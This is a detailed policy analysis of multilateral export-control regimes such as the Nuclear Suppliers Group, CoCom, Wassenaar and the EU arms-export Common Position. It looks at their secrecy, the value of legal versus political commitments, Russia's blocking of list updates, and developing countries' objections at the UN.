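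The State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), a confidential telegram to American embassies, explains why Washington was willing to publish the suppliers' rules. American officials would have preferred to wait until the group had adopted full-scope safeguards. But publication would help answer complaints about a "secret cartel", since critics might be imagining stricter rules than the suppliers had agreed. It would also satisfy the Dutch and Swedish governments, which were uneasy about the secrecy, and members of Congress who had criticized it.

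West German officials worried instead about how the public and parliament would react to the guidelines, which applied to exports to states without nuclear weapons and so seemed to discriminate between states even more than the NPT did. They tried to change the wording, with some support from Japan and Canada, but failed. While the guidelines were secret, governments had less reason to worry about how the distinction would look to voters.

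The members took care to publish together. Their chairman, a British diplomat, was to circulate a model for the letters to the IAEA, collect each government's draft and consult the others about any discrepancies. No government would publish until all were ready. The State Department liked this procedure because it kept any government from publishing early and reduced the risk that differences between the letters would suggest a split. It also let Washington hold back the text until after an international conference on the nuclear fuel cycle in October.

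Fifteen governments sent letters dated 11 January 1978, attaching the guidelines, the list, and criteria for technology transfers and for the physical protection of nuclear material. The IAEA (1978) published these in February. Each government wrote separately, as most of the Zangger Committee's members had done in 1974, so the suppliers could make their rules public without signing a common agreement.

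Publication had an immediate benefit, since other suppliers could see the rules and decide whether to follow them. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) lists a further letter, dated 1 March 1978, from Australia, which the founders had decided not to invite to join.

But publishing the rules did not remove suspicion of the meetings. Stewart quotes a British record in which French officials argue against meeting again in 1978. They expected a new meeting, and the problem of what to say about it in a communiqué, to revive non-members' feeling that the suppliers were ganging up on them.

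### Published lists and private refusals

A control list has to be public, at least in its national version, because companies need to know when they must apply for a licence. Customs officers also need a published rule to justify holding a shipment, especially if the exporter goes to court.

Britain faced this problem in 1978, when it wanted to stop inverters from reaching Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme. Inverters have many ordinary industrial uses, and only those with a particularly high operating frequency suit centrifuges. An official in the Department of Trade had misgivings about the effect on other trade but accepted, according to Stewart, that bringing inverters under export control was the only practicable way to stop the export. If the published entry is clear, the maker of an ordinary inverter can at least see that the control does not apply to it.

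A refusal is more sensitive than a list entry because it can reveal what a government knows about a particular buyer. Suppose a trading company orders high-frequency inverters, saying they are for a textile mill, and an informant reports that they are really for a centrifuge plant. If the government published its refusal and the reason, the buyers would learn that they had been found out. They could then order through another company and start looking for the informant. But if the government told nobody, a supplier in another country might fill the order.

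The nuclear suppliers adopted a compromise in 1992. A member that refuses to export a dual-use item notifies the others, and they do not approve such a transfer without first consulting that member. The notice need not include everything the member knows, so the member can warn its partners without revealing its source.

How well this works depends on who belongs to the group. Stewart found that Britain did not pursue the inverters through the group because France preferred informal contacts and British officials feared that the Soviet Union, also a member, might exploit the matter politically. The British officials instead contacted five countries they believed made the equipment and six others they thought could make it, but not the Soviet Union. The United States had similar concerns about inviting Brazil, because it did not want to expose its talks with Brazil to Moscow.

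The group now includes Russia and China. Governments probably still share their most sensitive intelligence only with closer allies, and they would have the same reason to do so under a treaty.

Members may also want to hide commercial information from each other. CoCom's governments saw the sales that other members' firms proposed, and some critics alleged that this allowed commercial espionage. OTA warned that these charges might be entirely unfounded.

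### Two kinds of deniability

Denying that an arrangement exists depends on secrecy, but denying that one owes anything under it does not.

France came close to denying that CoCom existed, although by the 1970s it was refusing to acknowledge the group more than keeping it secret. In 1978 an American congressional committee published a report by the president on multilateral export controls, which gave the value of the exceptions CoCom had approved. Yet German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organization, because other members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly. French ministers could presumably tolerate foreign reports about CoCom as long as they did not have to confirm them.

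Russia's nuclear trade with India shows how a government can deny an obligation. When the nuclear suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992, they let members honour existing contracts. India did not accept such safeguards, and Stewart mentions concern that Russia was breaking its commitment in 1994 by supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant. Russia maintained that the plant was exempt because it came under a 1988 agreement. It disputed only whether the group's rules applied to this sale, not whether the group or its rules existed. Other members could disagree, but they had no legal claim against Russia.

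A treaty would have given them one, and perhaps a tribunal to rule on it, but Russia could still have claimed the exemption.

Treaties have also been secret. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union attached a secret protocol on dividing Eastern Europe to their non-aggression pact, and Moscow denied that it existed until 1989. Under the UN Charter, an unregistered treaty can still be binding, but the parties cannot rely on it before the International Court of Justice or any other UN body. A secret export-control treaty would therefore lose some of the legal force that was the reason for having a treaty, while a political commitment has no legal force to lose.

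### Could a treaty protect the same information?

Suppliers could have published a treaty and put sensitive material in a confidential annex. The annex would have been little use for the control list, because exporters need to see it. It might have suited a list of suspicious buyers, but parliaments would have had to approve an annex they could not read, or trust a few members to read it for them.

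A treaty could more easily accommodate confidential meetings and refusal notices. The Arms Trade Treaty's parties discuss suspected diversion in closed meetings. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, and it allows a government facing a surprise inspection to cover sensitive equipment before the inspectors see it. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets that its inspectors learn.

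A treaty doesn't have to include inspections either. In *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) studied nearly 200 treaties and found that some have no monitoring provisions, some have very basic ones, and a few have elaborate systems. States also watch each other by their own means, such as satellites. A supplier treaty could have left intelligence gathering to its members, as the regimes do now.

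Inspections might cause problems if they covered suppliers' licensing decisions. To check whether a government had refused the right sales, an inspector would need to see the intelligence behind its decisions, which few governments would be likely to allow. The IAEA's inspectors do not face this problem because they visit nuclear facilities and do not need to know why a supplier refused a sale.

A treaty could therefore have protected much of what today's regimes keep private, but it would have been hard for parliaments to ratify without a public debate. German officials told OTA that ratifying CoCom would force governments to discuss and justify the embargo openly, which would make it less effective. This supports the view that governments kept CoCom a political commitment partly for secrecy. But the officials spoke almost 30 years after CoCom's founding, and they had an interest in avoiding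 such a debate.

### The cost to public scrutiny

In 1979 OTA found no public debate about technology transfer to communist countries in any of the allied countries it examined. Secrecy also made it hard to judge whether CoCom worked. American executives complained that European and Japanese firms evaded the rules with their governments' help, but their evidence was mostly anecdotal, and governments treated records of violations as highly sensitive.

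Secret deliberations can create suspicion, as a failed power-plant deal shows. In 1973 West Germany and the Soviet Union agreed on the economic terms of a $600 million nuclear plant at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, mainly because the Soviet Union had never accepted international inspections. The Germans announced in March 1976 that they had abandoned the project, officially because the two sides could not agree on supplying electricity to West Berlin. Many people suspected that American objections were the real reason, and that Washington wanted to protect the American reactor maker Westinghouse from a German competitor. German officials and businessmen disagreed about whether CoCom had given its final approval.

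CoCom rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests for exceptions it considered in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American officials might have been more careful about security, or they might have been protecting American firms. Outsiders could not tell which from these figures without knowing the reasons for each refusal.

Some scrutiny is possible without publicity. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, examined 76 requests that other members had sent to Washington in 1977. It found that the United States delayed more requests, and for longer, than other members did, and that some American officials did not know there were deadlines. The auditors could criticize the process publicly without disclosing the intelligence behind individual decisions.

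But a national auditor can examine only its own government. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says, in a description of itself that the IAEA circulated in 2026, that confidential meetings allow frank discussion and make consensus easier. It also says almost all the licences its members refused were for exports to states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The claim about refusals may well be true, but the group gives no figures or cases, so a buyer who suspects a commercial motive for a refusal cannot check it.

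## Does legal force make controls last and change conduct?

Speed and secrecy matter little if governments abandon a control once it becomes inconvenient. Supporters of treaties argue that a legal duty should make governments keep a promise longer and change more of their licensing decisions. Two supplier regimes without a treaty have had long periods of trouble, but states have also withdrawn from binding arms treaties. The European Union offers the closest comparison, because in 2008 it made its political code on arms exports legally binding and kept the same criteria.

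### The nuclear suppliers' long gap

The Nuclear Suppliers Group held its last full meeting of the 1970s on 20 and 21 September 1977. A working group met in mid-1978 to discuss exports on which several suppliers had set competing conditions, and then the meetings stopped for almost 13 years. The main cause was France's refusal to require full-scope safeguards. But Stewart also found that three leading members, Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union, had pushed for more meetings.

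American officials thought they had pressed France as far as they could, and hoped the international study of the fuel cycle would produce agreement on reprocessing before the suppliers discussed it again. Some also felt that the group should wait until after the NPT review conference of 1980, because nuclear export controls had become a sensitive topic. The study ended without a technical solution, and nobody had enough reason to call another meeting until the 1990s.

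No rule required the nuclear suppliers to meet. In 1975 Britain saw a need for a standing arrangement, preferably in Vienna so that the IAEA could take part, but the members never agreed on it. A treaty would probably have scheduled regular conferences, as the NPT does every five years. But CoCom met weekly without a treaty, so the nuclear suppliers could also have set a timetable without one.

Governments kept using the guidelines during the gap, and some went beyond them. The United States required full-scope safeguards under a 1978 law, and Germany also adopted the requirement before the group did. In 1992 British officials wrote that most members had announced some version of it, but that the terms varied and implementation had been "patchy". The more serious failure was that the group could not add to its list. Pakistan was buying mostly dual-use goods, which the guidelines did not cover,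 and it had working centrifuges by 1978.

In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee instead of trying to revive the NSG. This choice is some of the best evidence that a legal foundation helps. British officials said that the committee had more members, drew its authority from formal commitments under the NPT, and was harder to accuse of discrimination. They may also have wanted to pressure Switzerland, the committee chairman's home country. But because of its link to the treaty, the committee could do little about goods with ordinary industrial uses.

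The NPT also helped restart the suppliers' meetings. At its 1990 review conference, a committee called for better coordination of controls on items that the treaty did not mention, and for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme then made the matter urgent, and the group met in The Hague in March 1991. The Soviet representative in Vienna had argued for including major customers such as India, and the organizers called the meeting informal partly to placate him. But when Britain checked with Moscow, it found that the Soviet government welcomed the group's return.

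The group's political form made it easy to stop, but also let members restart it without asking any parliament. They then fixed the weakness that had let it lapse by agreeing in a memorandum to meet at least once a year and to exchange information on refused licences.

### Wassenaar with Russia inside

The Wassenaar Arrangement has met every year since 2022, but Russia has used the consensus rule to block many of the changes that other members want. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in *Dual-use and arms trade controls* that a Russian veto kept several additions off the control list, although the export control regimes still made small updates in 2025. In a separate overview, SIPRI says Russia has also vetoed new entries in the missile and nuclear regimes.

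The Wassenaar Arrangement's public statements give little sign of how hard it has been for members to agree. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports only that work on the control lists had "progressed". The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that members "updated and improved" the lists that year. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) states that the regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

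The blocked items include quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). A member can stop a proposal without voting against it by entering a "study reserve", which means that its experts need more time, and then never lifting it. In their undated *Declaration on the Temporary List of dual-use goods*, EU member states complain of the "continued, instrumental use of technical study reserves" against additions that had broad support. They do not name Russia, and because Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, outsiders cannot check who objected to what.

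Governments responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. The law firm Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries with national lists of emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. These lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a firm in one country may need a licence to export a machine that a competitor across the border can export without one. EU law partly addresses this by allowing member states to require a licence for items on another member state's published list, and the Commission compiles the lists for that purpose. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed to the July 2026 edition.

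A common EU list would solve the problem, but the Commission can only match commitments that member states have already accepted. Because Wassenaar was blocked, there was no decision to match. On 23 May 2025 the member states therefore told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted a new list on 8 September, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The list took effect the next day, just under six months after the member states' notice.

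The declaration on the temporary list expressly creates no legal rights or obligations, yet its signatories ask the Commission to put the items into binding EU law. The resulting law binds exporters in all 27 EU countries, including Cyprus, which is not a member of Wassenaar. Twenty-six of Wassenaar's 42 members thus changed their controls without Russia's consent, while remaining in the group and continuing to promote the same items there.

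The EU repeated the procedure in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes a second set of EU-only entries, in force since 20 November, based on commitments that the member states reported in April. These entries cover more chips and chipmaking tools, equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, 3D printers for explosives and propellants, and certain high-voltage semiconductors. The EU's ban on dual-use exports to Russia automatically covers new entries on the EU list.

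The EU can also miss legally binding deadlines. The European Commission's power to amend the control list ran for five years from September 2021, and the Commission had to report on its use of that power at least nine months before the period ended. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late. It lists six updates to the control list since 2021, so the delay did not interrupt the updates.

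The Wassenaar Arrangement held its latest reported plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) still lists Russia as a member. The members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting and vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. They scheduled their next plenary, the thirtieth-anniversary meeting, for December 2026.

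Many of the resulting changes loosened controls. When the EU copied the regimes' recent decisions, it raised the general power limit for one class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts and the threshold for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, tightened a significant control in the same period. It had controlled automated DNA and RNA synthesizers that could build chains of 1,500 bases, and it lowered that threshold to 500. The two groups have the same legal form and consensus rule, so membership is the most likely reason for the difference, though the technologies differ too.

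### Would a treaty have handled Russia better?

Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, argued in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that the nuclear and chemical groups would stay useful because even rival powers want to stop others from getting such weapons. He thought Wassenaar and the missile regime, by contrast, suited an era when the great powers competed less sharply. The record since then supports him only partly, because Russia has reportedly blocked changes to the nuclear list as well.

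In January 2024, Western officials discussed expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or continuing without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* recommends that like-minded suppliers form a coordinating group alongside the existing regimes, partly because negotiation with Russia and China will still be necessary. According to SIPRI, proposals for alternative arrangements have gained little support.

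A treaty would have helped only if it had contained the right rules. Under the general law of treaties, if a state commits a serious breach, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend the treaty towards it without its consent. But withholding consent under a consensus rule is not a breach. Most members regard the invasion of Ukraine as a breach of Wassenaar's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Even in a treaty, though, principles about responsible arms transfers might not have created a specific duty that the invasion violated. Majority voting on the control list would have solved the immediate problem, but a political commitment could have provided for that too.

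### States leave treaties as well

A treaty party that wants to leave usually has to give notice, and often reasons.

| Arrangement | Notice required | Must the state give reasons? | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Yes | The United States in 2019, which ended the treaty |
| NPT | 3 months | Yes | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Landmine convention | 6 months, or longer for a state at war | Yes | Five European states in 2025 and 2026 |
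| Cluster munitions convention | 6 months, or longer for a state at war | Yes | Lithuania in 2025 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | None | No | None |

The INF Treaty had strong legal protection and, in its early years, intrusive inspections. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued for more than four years. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August. Ratification in 1988 had required the approval of two-thirds of the senators, but the president could withdraw without a Senate vote.

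Russia then announced a political commitment not to deploy missiles of this kind unless the United States deployed similar ones. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium. It gave no notice period because none applied. Both the treaty and the moratorium failed once the governments' interests had diverged, but the treaty lasted more than 31 years and the moratorium about six.

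The 1997 landmine convention is closer to export controls because it bans the transfer of anti-personnel mines as well as their use. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and had left by February 2026. Unlike the American president, these governments first put the decision to their parliaments. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. Public debate did not stop any of the five from leaving, since their voters and legislators were as worried about Russia as their ministers were.

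The mine ban convention prevented Ukraine from withdrawing during the war, because a state that is fighting a war when its notice expires must stay in until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, and other parties objected that the text does not allow this. Ukraine's legal position is awkward, but the objections did not remove its military reasons for wanting mines.

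Leaving a treaty is harder than leaving a supplier regime because the process is public and slow and gives critics a fixed date to organize around. But counting departures makes treaties look less durable than they are, because a government that tires of a supplier regime does not have to leave. It can approve doubtful sales under national discretion and keep attending meetings, so the membership list stays the same. The American decision to disown its signature of the Arms Trade Treaty drew attention because it openly reversed a formal act.

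### How the EU code became binding

The 15 governments then in the EU adopted the Code of Conduct on Arms Exports in June 1998 as a political commitment. It set eight criteria for judging licence applications, including the buyer's human rights record, the risk of regional conflict and the risk that someone would divert the weapons. Governments promised to refuse a licence if there was a "clear risk" that the buyer would use the arms for internal repression. They also promised to tell each other about refusals. For three years after a refusal, any member considering essentially the same sale had to consult the government that had refused it, but could then approve the sale.

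EU governments had drafted a binding version of the Code of Conduct on Arms Exports by 2005. They did not adopt it until 8 December 2008, mainly because France tied its consent to ending the EU's arms embargo on China, not because of the draft's contents. France eventually dropped this condition during its EU presidency, and the embargo stayed in place.

The European Union's arms embargo on China is a political commitment. European leaders declared it in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, in a short statement that left each government to decide which goods it covered. France and Germany tried to end it between 2003 and 2005 but failed after strong American opposition. It has now lasted 37 years, longer than the INF Treaty, although governments have disagreed about its scope throughout.

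The new rule, called a Common Position, kept the eight criteria and made some changes:

- Governments now have a legal duty under the EU treaties to make their national policies conform to it.
- It covers brokering, transit and transfers of technology by electronic means, as well as physical exports.
- The human rights criterion also requires refusal if there is a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, the law that protects people in war.
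- Each exporting state must publish a national report.

No EU body checks individual licences, and the EU's Court of Justice has little jurisdiction over foreign and security policy. A government that approves a doubtful sale therefore faces little more risk of EU action than it did under the code. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped approving arms sales to Saudi Arabia while France and Britain continued, although the same binding criteria applied to all three.

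### What national courts did with the criteria

Legal force mattered more in national courts, but judges in different countries used it very differently. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel because of the clear risk of serious violations in Gaza. Dutch rules forbid licences that conflict with the country's international obligations, so the Common Position's binding status was directly relevant to the case. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the lower court should not have made the risk assessment itself. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the exports suspended in the meantime.

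Wallonia copied the EU criteria into its own law in 2012. In June 2019, Belgium's Council of State annulled several of the region's licences for Saudi Arabia because the regional government had not properly examined the buyer's conduct. In France, the highest administrative court declined in January 2023 to hear a challenge to sales to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. It held that the decisions were part of the conduct of foreign relations, which French judges do not review.

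The British case makes it harder to isolate the effect of making the EU's arms export criteria legally binding. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken humanitarian law in Yemen. The government paused new licences, redid its assessment and resumed approvals in July 2020. A second challenge failed in 2023. The judges applied British licensing guidance, which had included the EU criteria since 2000, when the EU code was still a political commitment. Judges can therefore apply a national rule even if the international commitment behind it is not binding.

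These cases mostly changed procedure. Courts made governments examine evidence and explain their decisions, and in several cases sales stopped for months or years. Governments usually still made the final judgement about risk, and could approve the same sale again after a better-documented review.

### The 2025 revision

EU governments completed another review of the Common Position in 2025. According to SIPRI, they strengthened the wording on risk assessment and made it easier to produce weapons jointly and to send arms to Ukraine. Stricter risk assessment can conflict with joint production. If French and German firms build a missile together and the German government blocks the export of the German components to a particular buyer, the French firm may lose the sale.

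Maletta (2025) connects the debate to Europe's rearmament after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Commission's measures call for easier movement of defence products within the EU and more similar national export policies. SIPRI reports that some governments resisted parts of the Commission's plans because they feared losing national oversight. These governments had already been subject to binding criteria for 17 years, so they are probably less worried about the legal form than about who decides.

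### What the export data can show

In August 2026, the EU's representative told the Arms Trade Treaty conference that member states had issued more than 31,000 arms export licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, and that they assess applications under legally binding criteria (The Brussels Times, *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*, 2026). These figures are weak evidence about restraint, because a licence permits an export but doesn't guarantee that it takes place. France, for example, issues licences before a contract is signed, so its totals include sales that never happen.

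Research on deliveries gives little reason to think the code had strong effects before it became binding. Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer (2010), in *The Organized Hypocrisy of Ethical Foreign Policy*, studied exports of major conventional weapons by France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 1992 to 2004. After allowing for other influences on sales, they found little evidence that governments that abused human rights or ruled autocratically were less likely to receive weapons from these four suppliers. Only the last six full years of their data fall under the code, and none fall under the Common Position, so the study cannot show whether binding law did better.

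Libya suggests that the Common Position did not dramatically change how EU governments behaved. In 2009, its first full year, they licensed well over €200 million of arms for Muammar Gaddafi's government, whose record of repression was already well known. They cut off sales in February 2011, after his forces had begun shooting protesters. Libya was only one buyer, however, so this is limited evidence.

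Research on other treaties suggests that when states comply with binding rules, the rules may not be the cause. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund obligation to leave certain payments unrestricted mostly complied with it. Jana von Stein reanalysed this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) and found that much of the obligation's apparent effect came from selection, since the countries that signed were already likely to leave those payments unrestricted.

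The EU's change partly avoids this problem because it bound every member state at once, including governments that might not have volunteered. But it also left no member state outside the rule for comparison. Suppose EU deliveries to repressive governments averaged 100 units a year before 2008 and 80 afterwards. If American deliveries to the same buyers fell from 50 to 40, also a fifth, the Common Position probably explains little of the European decline. If American deliveries stayed at 50, the binding rule would be a plausible cause, but Europe's financial crisis or a change in what the buyers wanted could explain the difference equally well.

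Timing also makes the effect of legal force hard to measure, because weapons delivered in 2010 were often licensed under the code, and governments that had agreed the new text in 2005 may have begun to apply it early. The Common Position widened the rules as well as making them binding, so even a clear fall in risky sales could not be attributed to legal force alone. Licence and delivery data also omit sales that firms never proposed because they expected a refusal, and a well-established rule might have its largest effect on those sales.

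## Do outsiders accept rules written by suppliers?

Supplier regimes also need help from countries that had no part in writing their rules. A non-member may make controlled goods itself, or have a port through which smugglers ship them. If its government thinks the rules are illegitimate, it may not apply them. Many governments object to the rules, and since 2021 a growing number have voted for United Nations resolutions that criticize the regimes.

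### What the objectors say

Pakistan objects at length to rules written by suppliers in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of statements from 32 governments and the European Union. It calls the export control regimes "exclusive cartels of suppliers"; in 1975, France had similarly feared joining a "cartel". Pakistan argues that non-members accept every duty in the non-proliferation treaties but have no say in the rules on access to technology. It says that members refuse sales for political and commercial reasons, and use catch-all controls to block very basic goods.

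Pakistan also accuses the regimes of double standards, because in 2008 the NSG exempted India from its guidelines. India can now buy foreign uranium although it has never accepted full-scope safeguards. Pakistan says these imports free up India's own uranium for weapons.

Egypt complains that suppliers mostly developed the regimes outside UN negotiating bodies, so the rules may not reflect the interests of the UN's wider membership. China says exporters, importers and users should settle such questions through "joint negotiations". It also accuses "certain States", evidently meaning the United States and its allies, of trying to turn the regimes into a new CoCom.

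These complaints are old. China notes that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has protested undue restrictions at every summit since 1998. *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (Beck, 2000) reports that the movement had accused the Australia Group of being part of a Western scheme to keep industrial supremacy.

Iran has argued at Chemical Weapons Convention meetings that parties should not apply the Australia Group's export controls to one another. This is awkward for both sides, because the group began as a response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. Australia put controls on eight chemical weapons ingredients in August 1984, and 14 other countries soon adopted similar ones. Iraq kept buying by exploiting differences between the countries' lists, so the 15 governments met in June 1985 to align their controls.

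### What the treaties promise

The objectors rely mainly on two treaty articles. Article IV of the NPT protects the parties' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. It also commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and gives them the right to take part.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise about chemicals. It also bars parties from restricting each other's peaceful chemical trade in ways incompatible with their obligations under the convention, even through another international agreement. Objectors say that the Australia Group restricts trade in this way.

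Suppose a fertilizer company wants to import a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel of a type that the Australia Group controls. The company's country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, has declared its chemical plants and lets inspectors visit them. If a supplier still refuses the sale, the objectors would say the supplier is treating a law-abiding party as a suspect, using a list that the convention's parties never agreed to.

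Suppliers reply that neither article entitles a country to a particular sale. SIPRI (2024) agrees that the treaties do not oblige parties to transfer technology, and adds that importers must first meet certain conditions. Germany told the UN that parties have also promised not to help anyone obtain these weapons, and argued that each government must decide for itself whether a sale would break that promise.

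The wording of Article IV supports the suppliers. The right to nuclear energy applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid parties to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Egypt's statement repeats the sentence without this condition. The right also belongs only to the treaty's parties, so Pakistan, which never joined, cannot claim it.

But the suppliers' reading also has a weakness, because a government's promise to facilitate exchange is worth little to the buyer if the government can refuse any sale on its own judgement, without giving reasons. Beck thought Article IV might conflict with the NSG's own principle that members should approve a sale only if they are satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation. No international court has settled the question.

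### The General Assembly votes

China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 2021. The Assembly's resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), is a non-binding recommendation. It notes "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, and urges governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". That wording closely follows Article XI but applies to all materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes.

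According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), 27 states sponsored the text. Four of them, Belarus, China, Kazakhstan and Russia, belong to the NSG, so some critics were insiders. A General Assembly committee approved the text by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. In December the full Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions.

A second resolution passed in December 2022, with 94 votes in favour according to SIPRI and 88 according to the Elcano Royal Institute. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a third by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. This was the first time more than half of the UN's 193 members voted in favour.

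Between 2021 and 2024, the number of supporters rose by 27 and the number of opponents stayed the same. Abstentions fell by 8, and the number of states that registered no vote fell by 19, from 30 to 11. China seems to have gained mostly by persuading governments that had not taken a position.

The text changed as support grew. The 2021 version said that control arrangements should be "open to participation by all States" and should impose "no restrictions" on the peaceful technology that developing countries need. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) says only that the arrangements should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and should not impose "undue restrictions".

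In other respects the 2024 text is harsher. It describes the restrictions as increasing and says that some states have tried to impose "unilateral coercive measures" through the regimes. It also drops a phrase that made the right to exchange technology subject to "relevant international obligations". Opponents forced a separate vote in committee, apparently on the paragraph about increasing restrictions, which survived by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2024).

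Regime members split over the resolutions. China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa supported all three, while India and Mexico abstained each time. Brazil, which had just chaired both the NSG and the missile regime, moved from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024. Argentina went from abstaining to voting against.

The votes probably overstate hostility to the regimes themselves. SIPRI thinks the resolution's supporters may have cared more about national export controls and sanctions imposed by the United States, the EU and other Western governments. Cuba's statement to the UN is mostly about the American embargo, which blocks Cuba's access to foreign goods with more than 10% American content. None of the regimes has such a rule. China complains about American restrictions on semiconductors, among other things. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has made the resolution a priority of the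 Global Security Initiative, China's wider diplomatic programme.

### How open are the regimes?

The suppliers say outsiders already have access to the rules. Anyone can read the control lists, and the IAEA has published the nuclear guidelines since 1978. Governments can adhere to most of the rules without joining the regimes. The regimes also send officials to explain their work to non-members. Brockmann records that the Australia Group held regional meetings for Latin American states in 2017 and African states in 2018.

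Canada told the UN that membership is open on "transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria", but by its own description, existing members must then agree by consensus. Politics can therefore keep out a country that meets the criteria. China tried to join the main regimes other than the NSG without success, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, and in 2016 it blocked India's application to the NSG. Alberque and Wright (2021) report in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that Italy delayed India's entry to the missile regime because of a dispute over two arrested Italian servicemen. China now urges the regimes to admit "all interested and eligible States", which leaves room to argue over who is eligible.

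The suppliers also deny that their controls do much economic harm. Australia says there is no evidence that cooperation in the regimes has ever caused a government to refuse an export for peaceful purposes. Outsiders cannot test this claim because refusals are confidential, but Beck reports that the US Commerce Department denied only 329 of nearly 11,000 licence applications in 1998, or about 3%.

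A low refusal rate is some evidence that controls don't hold back whole economies. But the refusals may have fallen heavily on a few countries. Delays also matter, since a hospital or factory may buy elsewhere if a licence takes too long.

### A legal duty without a common list

Suppliers' strongest legal reply to outsiders' objections is Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls. According to the Philippines' statement to the UN, governments must account for sensitive items, protect them physically, police their borders, and maintain effective controls on exports and on goods passing through their ports. The resolution defines the materials it covers partly by reference to "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which points governments towards the regimes' lists without requiring them to adopt one.

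Brockmann argues that the regimes gained legitimacy from Resolution 1540 and began to present their work as a public good that helps states comply with it. The resolution weakens the claim that export controls are only a suppliers' scheme, since all 15 members of the Security Council, including Pakistan, voted for it in 2004. It does less to justify the regimes' control over the lists, because a state can accept the duty to have controls and still want a say in what they cover.

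The Council has gone further with North Korea and Iran. Norway points out that the Council has used the regimes' guidelines and lists to define what nobody may sell to either country. Alberque and Wright say the missile regime's list forms the basis of such measures. China, which could have vetoed these resolutions, let a missile list it had no part in writing become binding on all UN members, at least for sales to those two countries.

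### Why do non-members copy the lists?

Many outsiders use the regimes' lists even though they had no say in them. Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan are formal adherents to the missile regime, and China and Israel have declared themselves adherents. Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, says that most parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions use the group's measures as a benchmark, and that many non-members apply its lists by adopting the EU's. Australia gives no count, but SIPRI also finds that many governments that supported the UN resolutions, or abstained on them, apply the regimes' lists. Pakistan criticizes the nuclear, chemical and missile regimes, but its control lists cover items from all three.

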